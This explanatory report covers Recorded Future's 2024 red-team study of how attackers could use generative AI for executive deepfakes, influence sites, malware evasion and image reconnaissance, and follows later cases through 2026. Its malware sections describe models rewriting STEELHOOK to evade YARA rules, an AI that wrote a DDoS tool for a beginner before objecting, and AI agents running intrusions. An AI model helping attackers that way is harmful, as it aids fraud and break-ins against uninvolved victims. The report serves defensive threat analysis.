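# Recorded Future's 2024 "Adversarial Intelligence" Report on Malicious Uses of AI

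## What did Recorded Future test, and how?

Recorded Future's *Adversarial Intelligence* (2024) examines how attackers could use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code on request. Insikt Group, the company's threat research division, published it on 19 March 2024. Its staff tested four tasks an attacker might attempt: impersonating company executives, spreading false stories through imitations of real websites, altering malware to evade detection tools, and searching public images for details of sensitive sites. This account is based on Recorded Future's web summary of the study, the company's press release, which Cybersecurity Asia ran as *Identifying Deepfakes & Influence Ops*, and press coverage, chiefly Williams (2024), *Recorded Future reveals potential AI exploitation in 2024*.

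### The company and its researchers

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat intelligence* as information about threats that has been analysed or enriched enough to give context for decisions. For example, a list of suspicious internet addresses is raw information that becomes intelligence when an analyst can tell a bank which gang runs the addresses and what the gang is after. The industry calls such a gang a "threat actor", a term that also covers lone criminals and state agencies.

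Christopher Ahlberg and Staffan Truvé founded Recorded Future in 2009. Its software gathers material from the open web, the dark web and technical sources, and clients read the results online. In September 2024, Mastercard announced that it would buy the company for $2.65 billion (Mastercard, 2024). According to the announcement, Recorded Future had more than 1,900 clients in 75 countries, including 45 national governments and over half of the Fortune 100. The seller, the investment firm Insight Partners, had paid $780 million in 2019, according to Recorded Future's *Our Story*. Mastercard completed the purchase in December 2024, so it did not own Recorded Future at the time of the March study.

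For the 2024 study, researchers at Recorded Future's Insikt Group played the part of attackers, though most of the group's work tracks real ones. Recorded Future launched the group (its name is Swedish for "insight") with a staff of analysts, linguists and security researchers under Levi Gundert, a former member of the US Secret Service (Recorded Future, 2017). Maggie McDaniel, then the group's vice president, explained in *An Inside Look at How Insikt Group Produces Leading Threat Research* that it chooses subjects based on its analysts' experience, customers' requirements and gaps in the industry's knowledge where the company might make a name for itself. She said it focused mainly on China, North Korea, Russia and Iran. The research also goes into the product Recorded Future sells, which gives the company a commercial interest in the threats it describes.

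### Red teaming and uplift

Security professionals call that kind of role-play red teaming. In *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to the military, where planners play the enemy to find their own weaknesses. They trace the colour to the red symbols that mark hostile forces on military maps. In computer security, a red team is an authorised group that imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation to help it improve its defences, according to NIST's *red team* entry.

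In AI policy, "red teaming" now more commonly means what NIST calls *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often with its developers' help. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that the search for flaws in individual models has displaced the broader exercise in critical thinking that the term once meant. Insikt Group's study was red teaming in the older sense, with AI as the attacker's tool and companies, audiences, malware detectors and industrial sites as the targets.

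This distinction determines who can act on the results. A developer can retrain a chatbot that testers coax into giving forbidden advice, but if a scammer uses a cloned voice to talk a finance clerk into a transfer, the clerk's employer has to change how it approves payments. Recorded Future therefore addressed its advice to possible victims, urging them to treat their executives' voices and faces, their branding and their public imagery as part of their "attack surface", the points where an attacker can reach them. The researchers used their own firm as a stand-in for a victim in at least one demonstration, and the web summary includes a still from a fake conference call with imitation Recorded Future executives.

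A red team can show that an attack works without showing that AI made much difference to it. That difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools and people already available. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If a search engine would have served the attacker equally well, there was no uplift, even if the chatbot's answer looks alarming.

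*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift" among leading institutions. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute was referring to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next. For cyberattacks, the most useful breakdown comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a greater number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger or better defended victims. Insikt Group's tasks fall into different categories. Helping malware evade a detector is efficacy uplift, while producing cheap machine-written articles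 for a propagandist is mainly volume uplift.

### Models anyone could get

Intelligence analysts and research engineers ran the tests together. They used large language models, which write text and code; multimodal models, which handle images as well as text; and text-to-speech models, which can read a script aloud in a chosen voice. Some were commercial products, and others were open-source models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The team used all of them "without any fine-tuning or additional training" to match what a real attacker could plausibly obtain. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which can specialize a general model.

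Recorded Future also wrote that clips of under a minute were enough to "train" the deepfake tools, which could suggest that it modified them. A voice-cloning tool always needs a sample of the voice it copies, though, so "train" probably means supplying that sample, which is ordinary use of the product.

The team used only models that anyone could download or subscribe to, so a fairly modest attacker could attempt whatever the team managed. The results therefore show the minimum such attackers could do in early 2024. This minimum applies more to the tools than to the people using them, because the testers were professionals and a beginner with the same software might have got less out of it.

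The tests put no ceiling on what a well-funded state could do. Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale of attackers that starts with amateurs and ends with top-priority operations by cyber-capable institutions. An organisation near the top of that scale can assemble its own data and train a model for the job, which is exactly what Insikt Group's design left out. Nor can one estimate the state's gain from the amateur's: across the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. (Those are tentative estimates from experts and simulated experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.)

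Failures in tests like these are weaker evidence than successes. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the tester has not found the prompt, added software or number of retries that would bring the ability out. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which presents a method for judging how likely a given misuse of AI is, calls this the capability elicitation problem. Testers can reduce the doubt by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. If it still fails, it probably cannot do the task without fine-tuning either. Insikt Group did not fine-tune the models because it wanted realistic access. Where its researchers reported that models struggled, readers can safely conclude only that those models struggled in that form and at that date.

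### The four tasks

The table follows the press release and uses two technical terms. A YARA rule is a pattern that analysts write to recognise malware, and the simplest kind looks for fixed strings of text or bytes. An industrial control system (ICS) is the equipment and software that run a physical process such as power generation, water treatment or manufacturing.

| Task | What AI could do | What still needed a person, or went wrong |
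|---|---|---|
| Impersonating executives | Produce pre-recorded deepfakes from public interviews and presentations, with clips of under a minute | Finding and preparing good audio; imitating someone live, where open-source tools were probably too slow and commercial ones asked for consent |
| Influence content on imitation websites | Write false stories at scale for a chosen audience, pick real images to go with them, help copy news and government sites | Building page templates convincing enough to pass for the real site |
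| Altering malware | Change the source code of small malware variants and scripts so that string-based YARA rules missed them | Getting correct code; keeping the program working after the change |
| Reconnaissance from images | Work out where a facility is, identify its ICS equipment and how that connects to other systems | Turning the extracted details into usable targeting information at scale |

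In every row, AI did part of the work and people did the rest, but the human work came at different stages. People had to prepare the raw material for deepfakes first, while with images they had to decide afterwards how the extracted facts could be used.

### The forecast for 2024

Recorded Future's main prediction was that targeted deepfakes and influence operations would be the most likely malicious uses of AI in 2024. A deepfake is AI-made audio, imagery or video that imitates a real person, and a targeted one is aimed at a particular victim, such as the staff of one company. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to change what an audience believes or does. Recorded Future treated malware and reconnaissance as more advanced uses that would benefit from later progress in generative AI.

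One likely reason for that order, visible in the table, is that some uses tolerate mistakes better than others. A fake voice has to convince a listener for a few minutes, and a false news story can convince readers despite a clumsy sentence, but a single mistake in altered malware may stop it from running. Forecasting what attackers will do takes more than test results, though. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, the likelihood of misuse depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. Threat-intelligence firms judge these for a living, so the forecast is best read as expert opinion informed by the tests.

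Insikt Group's view had also changed. In Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT launched, the group considered misuse by cybercriminals a more immediate threat than misuse by states, and it listed information operations among the state uses. Fourteen months later, it placed influence operations near the top of its list. The two rankings are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one sorted mainly by who would misuse the technology and the later one by how. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the group wrote that generative AI had helped states scale up influence operations in a year when more than 70 countries held elections. That fits the forecast, although the assessment comes from the group that made it.

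Recorded Future also claimed that open-source models were nearly as effective as the best available. If that was right, it limited how much commercial AI companies could do about misuse. A company can refuse requests, check consent or close an account on its own service, but it can't do this when an attacker runs someone else's model on their own computer. Recorded Future added that attackers could get around the safeguards on commercial products too. It expected heavy investment in generative AI to strengthen attackers at every level of resources and put more organisations at risk. Its own results, however, showed that open-source tools were weaker for live imitation of a voice or face. Their delay was probably a serious handicap, and an attacker would almost certainly have had to use a commercial service and defeat its consent check.

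### The art of the possible

Recorded Future said in the press release that the tests were meant to illustrate "the art of the possible". This is a more modest aim than measuring how often attacks succeed, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Goldstein and Sastry's framework distinguishes whether a system can do a harmful thing at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). Red teaming mostly tests plausibility, which a single success can be enough to show. As a cautionary example, they cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with other tools such as Google. Later studies that did look for uplift gave what Goldstein and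 Sastry call "a messier picture".

Measuring the uplift from voice cloning would require knowing how many frauds criminals attempt and how often they succeed, with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten criminal groups each attempt twenty payment frauds a year and 1 per cent of attempts work, which makes two successful frauds. If, with voice cloning, each group makes forty attempts and 1.5 per cent work, the total rises to six. That is a threefold uplift, due partly to more attempts and partly to a higher success rate. A convincing fake conference call doesn't provide any of these figures. It shows only that the success rate with cloning could be above zero, and not how often the same criminals would have succeeded with an ordinary phone call and a good story.

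The standard way to get such figures is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. This would be unethical for many crimes, but there are partial substitutes. For example, Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding an experiment on AI-written phishing to the mock phishing emails that companies already send to train staff.

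Some of Insikt Group's findings concern performance. The researchers reported lower detection rates for altered malware, and they expected influence content to become about a hundred times cheaper than content from troll farms and human writers. The cost estimate is at least a comparison with the older method, but it is a projection and doesn't measure whether anyone believes the content.

In September, Recorded Future (2024) also examined observed use, with an analysis of 82 deepfakes that Insikt Group had found in circulation, sorted by target and purpose. The collection shows that people were making such fakes and suggests what they wanted from them. It can't be used to calculate a success rate, because investigators are least likely to find the most convincing fakes.

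## How much did AI help with impersonation and influence content?

AI made synthetic voices, faces and articles cheap to produce, but people still did most of the work of turning them into successful frauds or campaigns that reached an audience. This was true in Insikt Group's tests in early 2024, and it fits most of what criminals and propagandists have done since.

### Imitating an executive

Recorded Future reported that the software in its impersonation test, which included the fake call with the company's own executives, needed less than a minute of material. Any executive who gives interviews or speaks at conferences has far more than that online.

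A person still had to find a suitable clip and clean it up, according to the press release that Cybersecurity Asia carried. Cloning software copies the sounds in a clip, so applause, music or a second speaker can spoil the imitation. The work is tedious, but it is a small effort for someone hoping for a payment worth millions.

Cloning a voice or face live was harder than making a recording in advance because open-source tools had a delay. During a call, the software has to convert the fraudster's speech, and perhaps their face, while the victim waits, and a long pause after every remark would make most people suspicious. Commercial tools required evidence that the person being cloned had consented.

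### Frauds from 2024 to 2026

One of the best-known deepfake frauds had already taken place within these limits. On 29 January 2024, seven weeks before Insikt Group published its study, Hong Kong police received a report that a multinational firm had lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million) in 15 transfers. HKFP (2024) reported that a finance employee had joined a video conference in which every other participant was fake. Police said the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the people they impersonated from YouTube, and that the fakes were pre-recorded and did not interact with the victim. Fortune (2024) later named the firm as Arup, the British design company, and reported that the employee had been suspicious at first. The recordings may have worked because an employee who joins a call to take orders from the chief financial officer might not expect to say much.

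Insikt Group's test showed that anyone with open-source software and some patience could get what they needed to commit a kind of crime that already existed.

The later cases look more like conversations. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that three people face US charges over a scheme that prosecutors say ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice or image in calls with an employee, asked for help with a confidential transaction, and then sent the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm, who was also played by members of the group. The three were awaiting extradition in November 2026, so these are still allegations.

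In Italy, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, in a scheme that began in February 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, followed by a phone call in an AI copy of a senior lawyer's voice. The chairman then told his finance department to send the money. Authorities recovered roughly €53 million, and some €36 million was still missing in September, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The year before, fraudsters used an AI imitation of an Italian minister's voice to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which was later recovered.

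The US and Italian accounts don't specify whether the voices were live. A recording could have delivered the instructions, but it couldn't have answered the questions a secret transaction tends to raise.

The clearest example of live imitation involves an ordinary employee rather than an executive. The US Department of Justice alleges that staff at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary hid an employee's departure and collected that person's salary until May 2025. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for a video call with the employee, the defendants allegedly sent an imposter who used an AI program to look like the employee.

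The delay that held back live cloning in early 2024 is therefore probably not much protection in 2026. The accounts of these cases do not identify the software, so it is less clear whether open-source tools became fast enough or criminals found ways around the consent checks on commercial ones. A short delay also matters less on a phone call than in a video conference, since the victim may blame it on the line.

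The sums do not measure how much AI contributed. The Fideuram fraud began with a text message that could have been written without AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that the defendant who mainly played the lawyers in the US case kept a handwritten script, headed "Lawyer Call", meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. The fraudsters also needed bank accounts in several countries and a way to move the money on.

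Most of their attempts probably failed, too. The six losses that ABC News lists add up to about $32 million, an average of a little over $5 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the alleged $129 million total came from about two dozen companies. The group had targeted thousands, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, so perhaps one in a hundred or fewer sent money. This is a rough guess, since the listed losses may be unusually large, but it suggests the scheme relied on many attempts as well as good imitations.

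### Checking a payment

Insikt Group advised confirming large payments and sensitive operations through several channels besides conference calls and internet telephony, such as encrypted messaging or email.

The later frauds show that confirming an instruction through a second channel is not enough. Fideuram's chairman received an instruction on WhatsApp and a confirmation by phone, but the fraudsters controlled both. In the US case, the second opinion from a lawyer was part of the fraud. A check is only useful if the company chooses the channel, for example by calling the chief executive back on a number already on file. Requiring more than one employee to approve large payments also helps, because both schemes relied on one person believing the story and keeping quiet about it.

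### Cheap articles, expensive websites

In the influence test, AI wrote targeted stories at scale, maintained complex narratives and chose the pictures. It could only help people with the imitation websites, because the page templates (the reusable designs, including masthead, menus and layout) still needed human work to be believable. Regular readers of a newspaper know what its front page looks like, so they are more likely to notice a flawed template than a dull sentence in a story.

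In its press release, Recorded Future forecast that the cost of producing content "will likely decrease by 100 times" compared with troll farms (organisations that pay people to post under false identities) and human writers. The company's web summary gave no figure. The forecast covered only content, which is one part of a campaign's cost.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a propagandist wants 1,000 articles at $10 each and also pays for site templates and distribution:

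| Invented costs | Human writers | Writing 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 articles | $10,000 | $100 |
| Site templates | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Distribution | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $15,000 | $5,100 |

The campaign becomes about three times cheaper, not a hundred times. Even free articles would bring the total down only to $5,000.

The propagandist might prefer to spend the same $15,000 and publish more. If distribution costs $3 per article, as in the table, and the templates can be reused, the budget covers about 4,200 articles, roughly four times as many as before. If the propagandist doesn't promote the articles, it covers 130,000. Cheap writing therefore makes it tempting to publish huge amounts of material that hardly anyone will see.

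### What the campaigns did with it

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika that covered nine campaigns, is the largest test of the forecast so far. It found that AI had made influence operations easier and cheaper to create but did not estimate by how much, so the hundredfold figure is still unconfirmed.

Researchers found more evidence of a rise in volume. One network of at least 30 YouTube channels, which researchers call Shadow Play, had produced more than 4,500 video essays with AI-generated narration by 2023. Recorded Future's Insikt Group has documented similar growth in CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. In June 2024, it reported that CopyCop had registered 120 new websites in three days and invented more than 1,000 author profiles. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025)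 reports that the network added about 300 more sites in the first nine months of 2025 and began to publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

CopyCop's methods also support Insikt Group's earlier warning about open-source models. Its operators appear to write their articles with two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a freely downloadable language model, with the safety restrictions removed. They run these on their own machines, and Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

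The quality of the content has not increased as much as its volume. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy consider earlier expectations of sophisticated AI propaganda "largely overstated". They describe poor grammar, stiff AI-generated presenters and profile pictures that still carry a watermark. CopyCop has published articles with the instructions to the AI left in the text. A Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

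Templates also remain a problem. Several CopyCop sites still had the sample design that came with their publishing software, including its made-up masthead, "The World Times", which appeared on both the Turkish and the Ukrainian site. CopyCop mostly avoids the problem by inventing local newspapers instead of copying real ones, so readers have no original to compare them with. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, cloned the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judge some of its sites fairly convincing, but the sites attracted little attention.

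### Who saw it

Researchers differ on how much of this material reaches people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report minimal engagement with CopyCop's posts, but they also cite a finding by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement from real users and had entered mainstream political debate.

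Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of content on the same sites as one. CopyCop fills its sites with AI rewrites of ordinary news until it needs a site for a targeted story, such as a fake interview with a whistleblower. People probably prepare the targeted stories, sometimes with deepfakes, and pro-Russian influencers spread them. AI lowered the cost of the rewrites most, but fewer people saw them than the targeted stories. Of 35 sites aimed at the United States, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or come up on social media by September 2025. Insikt Group had noticed the same split in June 2024, when the new AI-written articles received little or no amplification.

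Video has not solved the distribution problem either. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) describes a Russian network of more than 500 social media accounts that posted videos with AI voiceovers. Insikt Group concluded that the network got very little engagement and very likely had minimal impact on public opinion. Shadow Play's channels got 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw few signs of real interest, with no comments under some videos and probably fake ones under others.

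These findings cover only detected campaigns. Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion, because people can believe a story without clicking on it or share it to mock it. Still, the evidence up to late 2025 suggests that these campaigns are limited mainly by distribution, and making text easier to produce does little to improve distribution.

### Political deepfakes

Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) makes a stronger claim about deepfakes of public figures, that they had "almost certainly" affected elections more tangibly than any other use of generative AI up to then. The claim rests partly on 82 deepfakes that Insikt Group found in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Scams, often involving bogus investments, were the largest category at 26.8 per cent. Another 25.6 per cent attributed false statements to someone, and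 15.8 per cent were electioneering. Character assassination and non-consensual pornography made up 10.9 per cent each.

The evidence of an effect on elections is thinner. A fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing electoral fraud appeared two days before the country's 2023 parliamentary election, during a media blackout. The timing shows that its makers hoped to sway the vote. Insikt Group also cites a Turkish presidential candidate who withdrew in May 2023 after the release of an alleged sex tape. That was before the period the collection covers, and the tape was only allegedly a deepfake. Both cases are reasons to worry, but neither shows an effect on the result.

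"Adversarial Intelligence" also cites a survey from other research that is relevant to executive fraud. In it, 72.7 per cent of respondents could correctly identify a deepfake of a familiar person, but only 43.9 per cent could identify one of an unfamiliar person. The lower figure probably applies better to a finance clerk who has heard the chief executive speak twice.

### Tracking a brand

Insikt Group advised organisations, especially those in the media and the public sector, to watch for influence operations that use their branding or content. In its later work on Operation Undercut, it warned that a news organisation can lose readers' trust and advertisers when it is impersonated. It also recommended keeping an inventory of copyrighted recordings, because many deepfakes reuse old clips and the copyright owner may be able to have the deepfakes taken down.

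Searching for misuse of a brand works best against operations that imitate real organizations. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, can search for sites that use its name, and CopyCop did set one up. But CopyCop also set up at least 141 sites for French news outlets that do not exist, so they have no real owner to notice the fake and complain. Platforms, governments and researchers have to find those sites by looking for shared servers and registration details.

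## How much did AI help with malware and reconnaissance?

In early 2024, AI could alter small malicious programs to evade the simplest detection rules and pick out details in pictures of industrial sites. But its code often broke, and people still had to work out what the details meant. Models have since become much better at programming, and field reports from 2026 describe attackers using them to work faster, mostly with familiar methods.

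### How defenders recognise malware

Imagine a harmless program that renames every photo in a folder and shows the message "Sorting your holiday photos". A string-based YARA rule could identify it by that message. If the author changes the message to "Tidying your pictures", the rule no longer matches, even though the program works the same way.

Behavioural detection would catch both versions because it responds to what a program does rather than what its code looks like, and both rename hundreds of files within seconds. Security software treats this as suspicious because ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, behaves similarly. A real photo organiser does the same thing, however, so this method can cause false alarms.

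Other rules are harder to evade than a simple string match. A complex YARA rule combines several features, such as a file's size, its structure and distinctive code fragments, so changing one message is not enough. Sigma rules describe suspicious events in a computer's logs, and Snort rules describe suspicious network traffic. Even if an attacker rewords a program that steals passwords, the program still has to send them somewhere, which creates traffic that a Snort rule can look for.

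### The STEELHOOK test

Insikt Group asked a language model to rewrite STEELHOOK, malware associated with the Russian state hacking group APT28. According to The Hacker News' *From Deepfakes to Malware* (2024), the model produced versions that evaded detection by simple string-based YARA rules. The researchers knew which rules they had to beat, but real attackers often don't, because security companies keep many of their rules private.

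Escaping a rule only helps an attacker if the program still works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 new versions, of which 60 escape the rule and 30 still run properly. If the two results are unrelated, about 18 versions do both. The overlap would probably be smaller, because the more code a model changes, the more likely it is to break something.

The models in the test made syntax errors and struggled to keep the malware working. They could also process only a limited amount of text at once, which made larger programs difficult to handle. An Insikt analyst told The Hacker News that attackers could already get around this limit, so it was probably the least important of these obstacles even in 2024.

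An attacker needs only one version that works, so AI can help even when its failure rate is high. Someone who can test and repair code may not mind discarding 99 failed versions, while a beginner may not be able to tell which version works. How much AI helped therefore depended heavily on the attacker's skill. It also helped less than it might have because malware authors had tools for disguising code long before language models existed.

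Any advantage lasts only until defenders write a new rule, and they can automate that work too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Recorded Future had a feature, AutoYARA, that generates YARA rules automatically, so the company sells a product that addresses the problem it demonstrated.

Insikt Group's spokesperson said that complex YARA rules, Sigma and Snort would "almost certainly" remain reliable for the foreseeable future. This was a reasonable forecast from a test that mainly changed how the code looked, but it depended partly on how quickly models would improve.

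### Better code since 2024

The size limit has weakened most. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, far more than a small malicious script. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the job in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Sumner's project also shows that AI can now completely rewrite a program without changing what it does, at least with an expert in charge. Criminals do not always have that expertise. Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's threat research group, studied records left by attackers' AI tools, including the attackers' instructions to the models. It found in 2026 that skilled attackers built sophisticated tools, while beginners got programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve.

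One of these beginners appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted a tool that would use them to flood websites with traffic. The AI wrote the basic tool. The attacker then complained that devices were not connecting properly and asked questions that showed little understanding of the code. The AI began to object only after it had delivered the tool. In another case, an experienced bulk-mail operator used AI to build a large mailing system, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

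These records overrepresent careless attackers, since careful ones leave fewer files for researchers to find. Even so, they suggest that faulty code is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. An attacker can now ask the model to fix its mistakes, although someone still has to notice them.

Attackers still often produce faulty code when they hurry. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) appeared within days after two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed in October 2026. Most did not work, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated.

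### AIM3, a scale for AI malware

Recorded Future later created the AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3), a scale for how far malware depends on AI. The examples below come from Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which covers cases up to late 2025.

| Level | How attackers use AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Prototypes and demonstrations | PROMPTFLUX, which used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code |
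| 2. Adopting | Help with ordinary work, such as research, phishing emails and programming | OSSTUN, a system for controlling infected computers that the state-sponsored group APT41 was developing with Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | AI generates commands or adapts code during an attack | LameHug, an information stealer attributed to APT28 |
| 4. Transforming | AI plans and carries out several steps, with people involved in decisions | A spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool |
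| 5. Scaling | AI runs whole campaigns without human oversight | None verified |

PROMPTFLUX is close to the "self-augmenting malware" that Insikt Group told organisations to prepare for in 2024. Google considered it experimental, so it ranks at the bottom of the scale, which measures how seriously attackers use a technique as well as how clever it is.

LameHug is more significant. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, discovered it and attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, the group associated with STEELHOOK. The program contacts a language model over the internet to generate commands that gather information about the infected computer. Because it needs this connection, companies can also defend against it by blocking or monitoring connections to AI services that their staff have no reason to use. Recorded Future found no confirmed malware that carried its own model and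 ran it on the victim's machine.

Anthropic described the Level 4 case as the first reported spying campaign organised by AI, but critics dispute this because people still did about 10 per cent of the work, at certain decision points.

The scale does not measure damage. Ransomware that someone wrote with a chatbot's help could be rated Level 2 even if it shut down a hospital, and a Level 4 system might fail to break into anything.

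In September 2026, Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* placed most of the AI malware observed in the first half of the year at Levels 1 to 3. Attackers were mainly using AI for narrow tasks within existing methods. PromptSpy, for example, is Android malware that uses Gemini to interpret a phone's screen, which helps it stay installed on different devices. In attacks on Ukrainian organisations, the makers of CANFAIL used AI-written decoy code to confuse analysts.

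The finding was accurate for its period but soon became incomplete. Two months later, according to Otto, Google reported an attack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. That seems to fit Recorded Future's description of Level 5.

### What other investigators found

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found much less working AI malware than headlines suggest. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), it collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from customers' computers. It found only 12 there, about 3 per cent. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

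AI played a smaller role than even the 12 samples suggest, since the researchers included some only for how attackers delivered them. One was a malicious file that arrived alongside AI-themed bait. The clearest sign of AI's help came from FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think its makers partly wrote with a language model. Seven versions appeared in six days in January 2025.

Palo Alto's software detected all 12, using the same methods that catch conventional malware. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how attackers write malware but not how it behaves when it runs. This supports Insikt Group's advice on behavioural detection, but the data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The researchers also started from malware they already knew had some connection to AI, so they would have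 missed AI-written code that left no sign of its origin.

In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a more recent set of interviews with Unit 42 staff, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza says that attackers were applying AI to methods they already used and had not gained meaningfully new abilities. His colleague Richard Emerson describes one ransomware operation in which an AI agent, a system that can take actions towards a goal, handled every stage of the attack but was not fully autonomous.

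Google's researchers described a more alarming case. The security news site CyberInsider reported in September 2026 that a criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch an operation for stealing passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. It compromised thousands of credentials. The agents handled errors as they arose and did not need continuous instructions. Google considered the speed and independence new, but not the hacking techniques.

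These accounts are more compatible than they appear, because Recorded Future and Unit 42 mainly counted malware, while Google and Talos also watched attackers at work. A criminal might use AI to choose targets and to write and debug a program that itself contains no AI. AI malware can therefore be rare and mostly basic even while attackers use AI a great deal. The low AIM3 ratings are good evidence about the malware, but they probably understate how much AI helps the people who make it.

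### Several layers of detection

Insikt Group advised organisations to invest in layered and behavioural detection in case attackers managed to build malware that keeps changing its own code. With layered detection, a program that gets past one check should still have to get past others.

In Unit 42's data, for example, a fake recipe application reached more than 50 organisations. It initially avoided detection partly because it had a valid digital signature, which normally shows that software comes from an identified publisher. Other checks then found that software from this publisher was unusual in the organisation and that much of the file appeared to be compressed or encrypted. A separate analysis confirmed that the application was malicious, and the security software blocked it.

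Recorded Future gave similar advice in September 2026, warning that no single control would reliably catch all AI-enabled malware. Autonomous tools have not yet made that advice obsolete. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to Google, such tools often left recognisable traces, though the company expects later versions to be harder to detect. Speed may become the bigger problem, because an attack that takes six hours can be over before an analyst reads the alarm the next morning.

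### Reading pictures of industrial sites

The public images in the reconnaissance test included aerial pictures. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that such images could reveal a facility's location and control equipment, as well as manufacturers, models and software versions.

People still had to turn those details into something an attacker could use. For example, a model might identify an oven from the maker's badge in a photo on a bakery's website, and recognise the town from the street outside. But the photo does not show whether the oven is connected to the internet or whether the bakery has since replaced it, and the model may have misread the badge. Whether a detail about a power station is useful to an attacker depends on the answers to similar questions.

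Recorded Future considered it difficult to produce targeting information at scale because some of the AI's image descriptions could be wrong, and an analyst would have to check them. This is manageable for one picture but much harder for a thousand. Investigators could already work out where photographs were taken and identify equipment by hand, so the likely benefit was mainly speed, or volume uplift in the terms used earlier.

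### Reconnaissance by real attackers

Attackers were already using AI for research when Insikt Group published its study. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that APT28 had used language models to "understand satellite communication protocols, radar imaging technologies, and specific technical parameters", as The Hacker News reported.

That disclosure shows that a capable state group found the models worth using, but it is weak support for the image test. APT28 was learning how radar imaging works, which it could also have done from manuals and textbooks. That is very different from finding a particular site in a photograph and working out how to attack it.

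Later cases come closer to target selection, though the targets are mostly people, accounts and computer networks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used language models to profile valuable targets and write disguised malware. The Iranian group APT42 used AI to find email addresses and research its targets in public sources. Another China-linked group tried to design an agent that could examine a target's network and decide what to do next, but CyberInsider reports that the group got no further than trying to build it.

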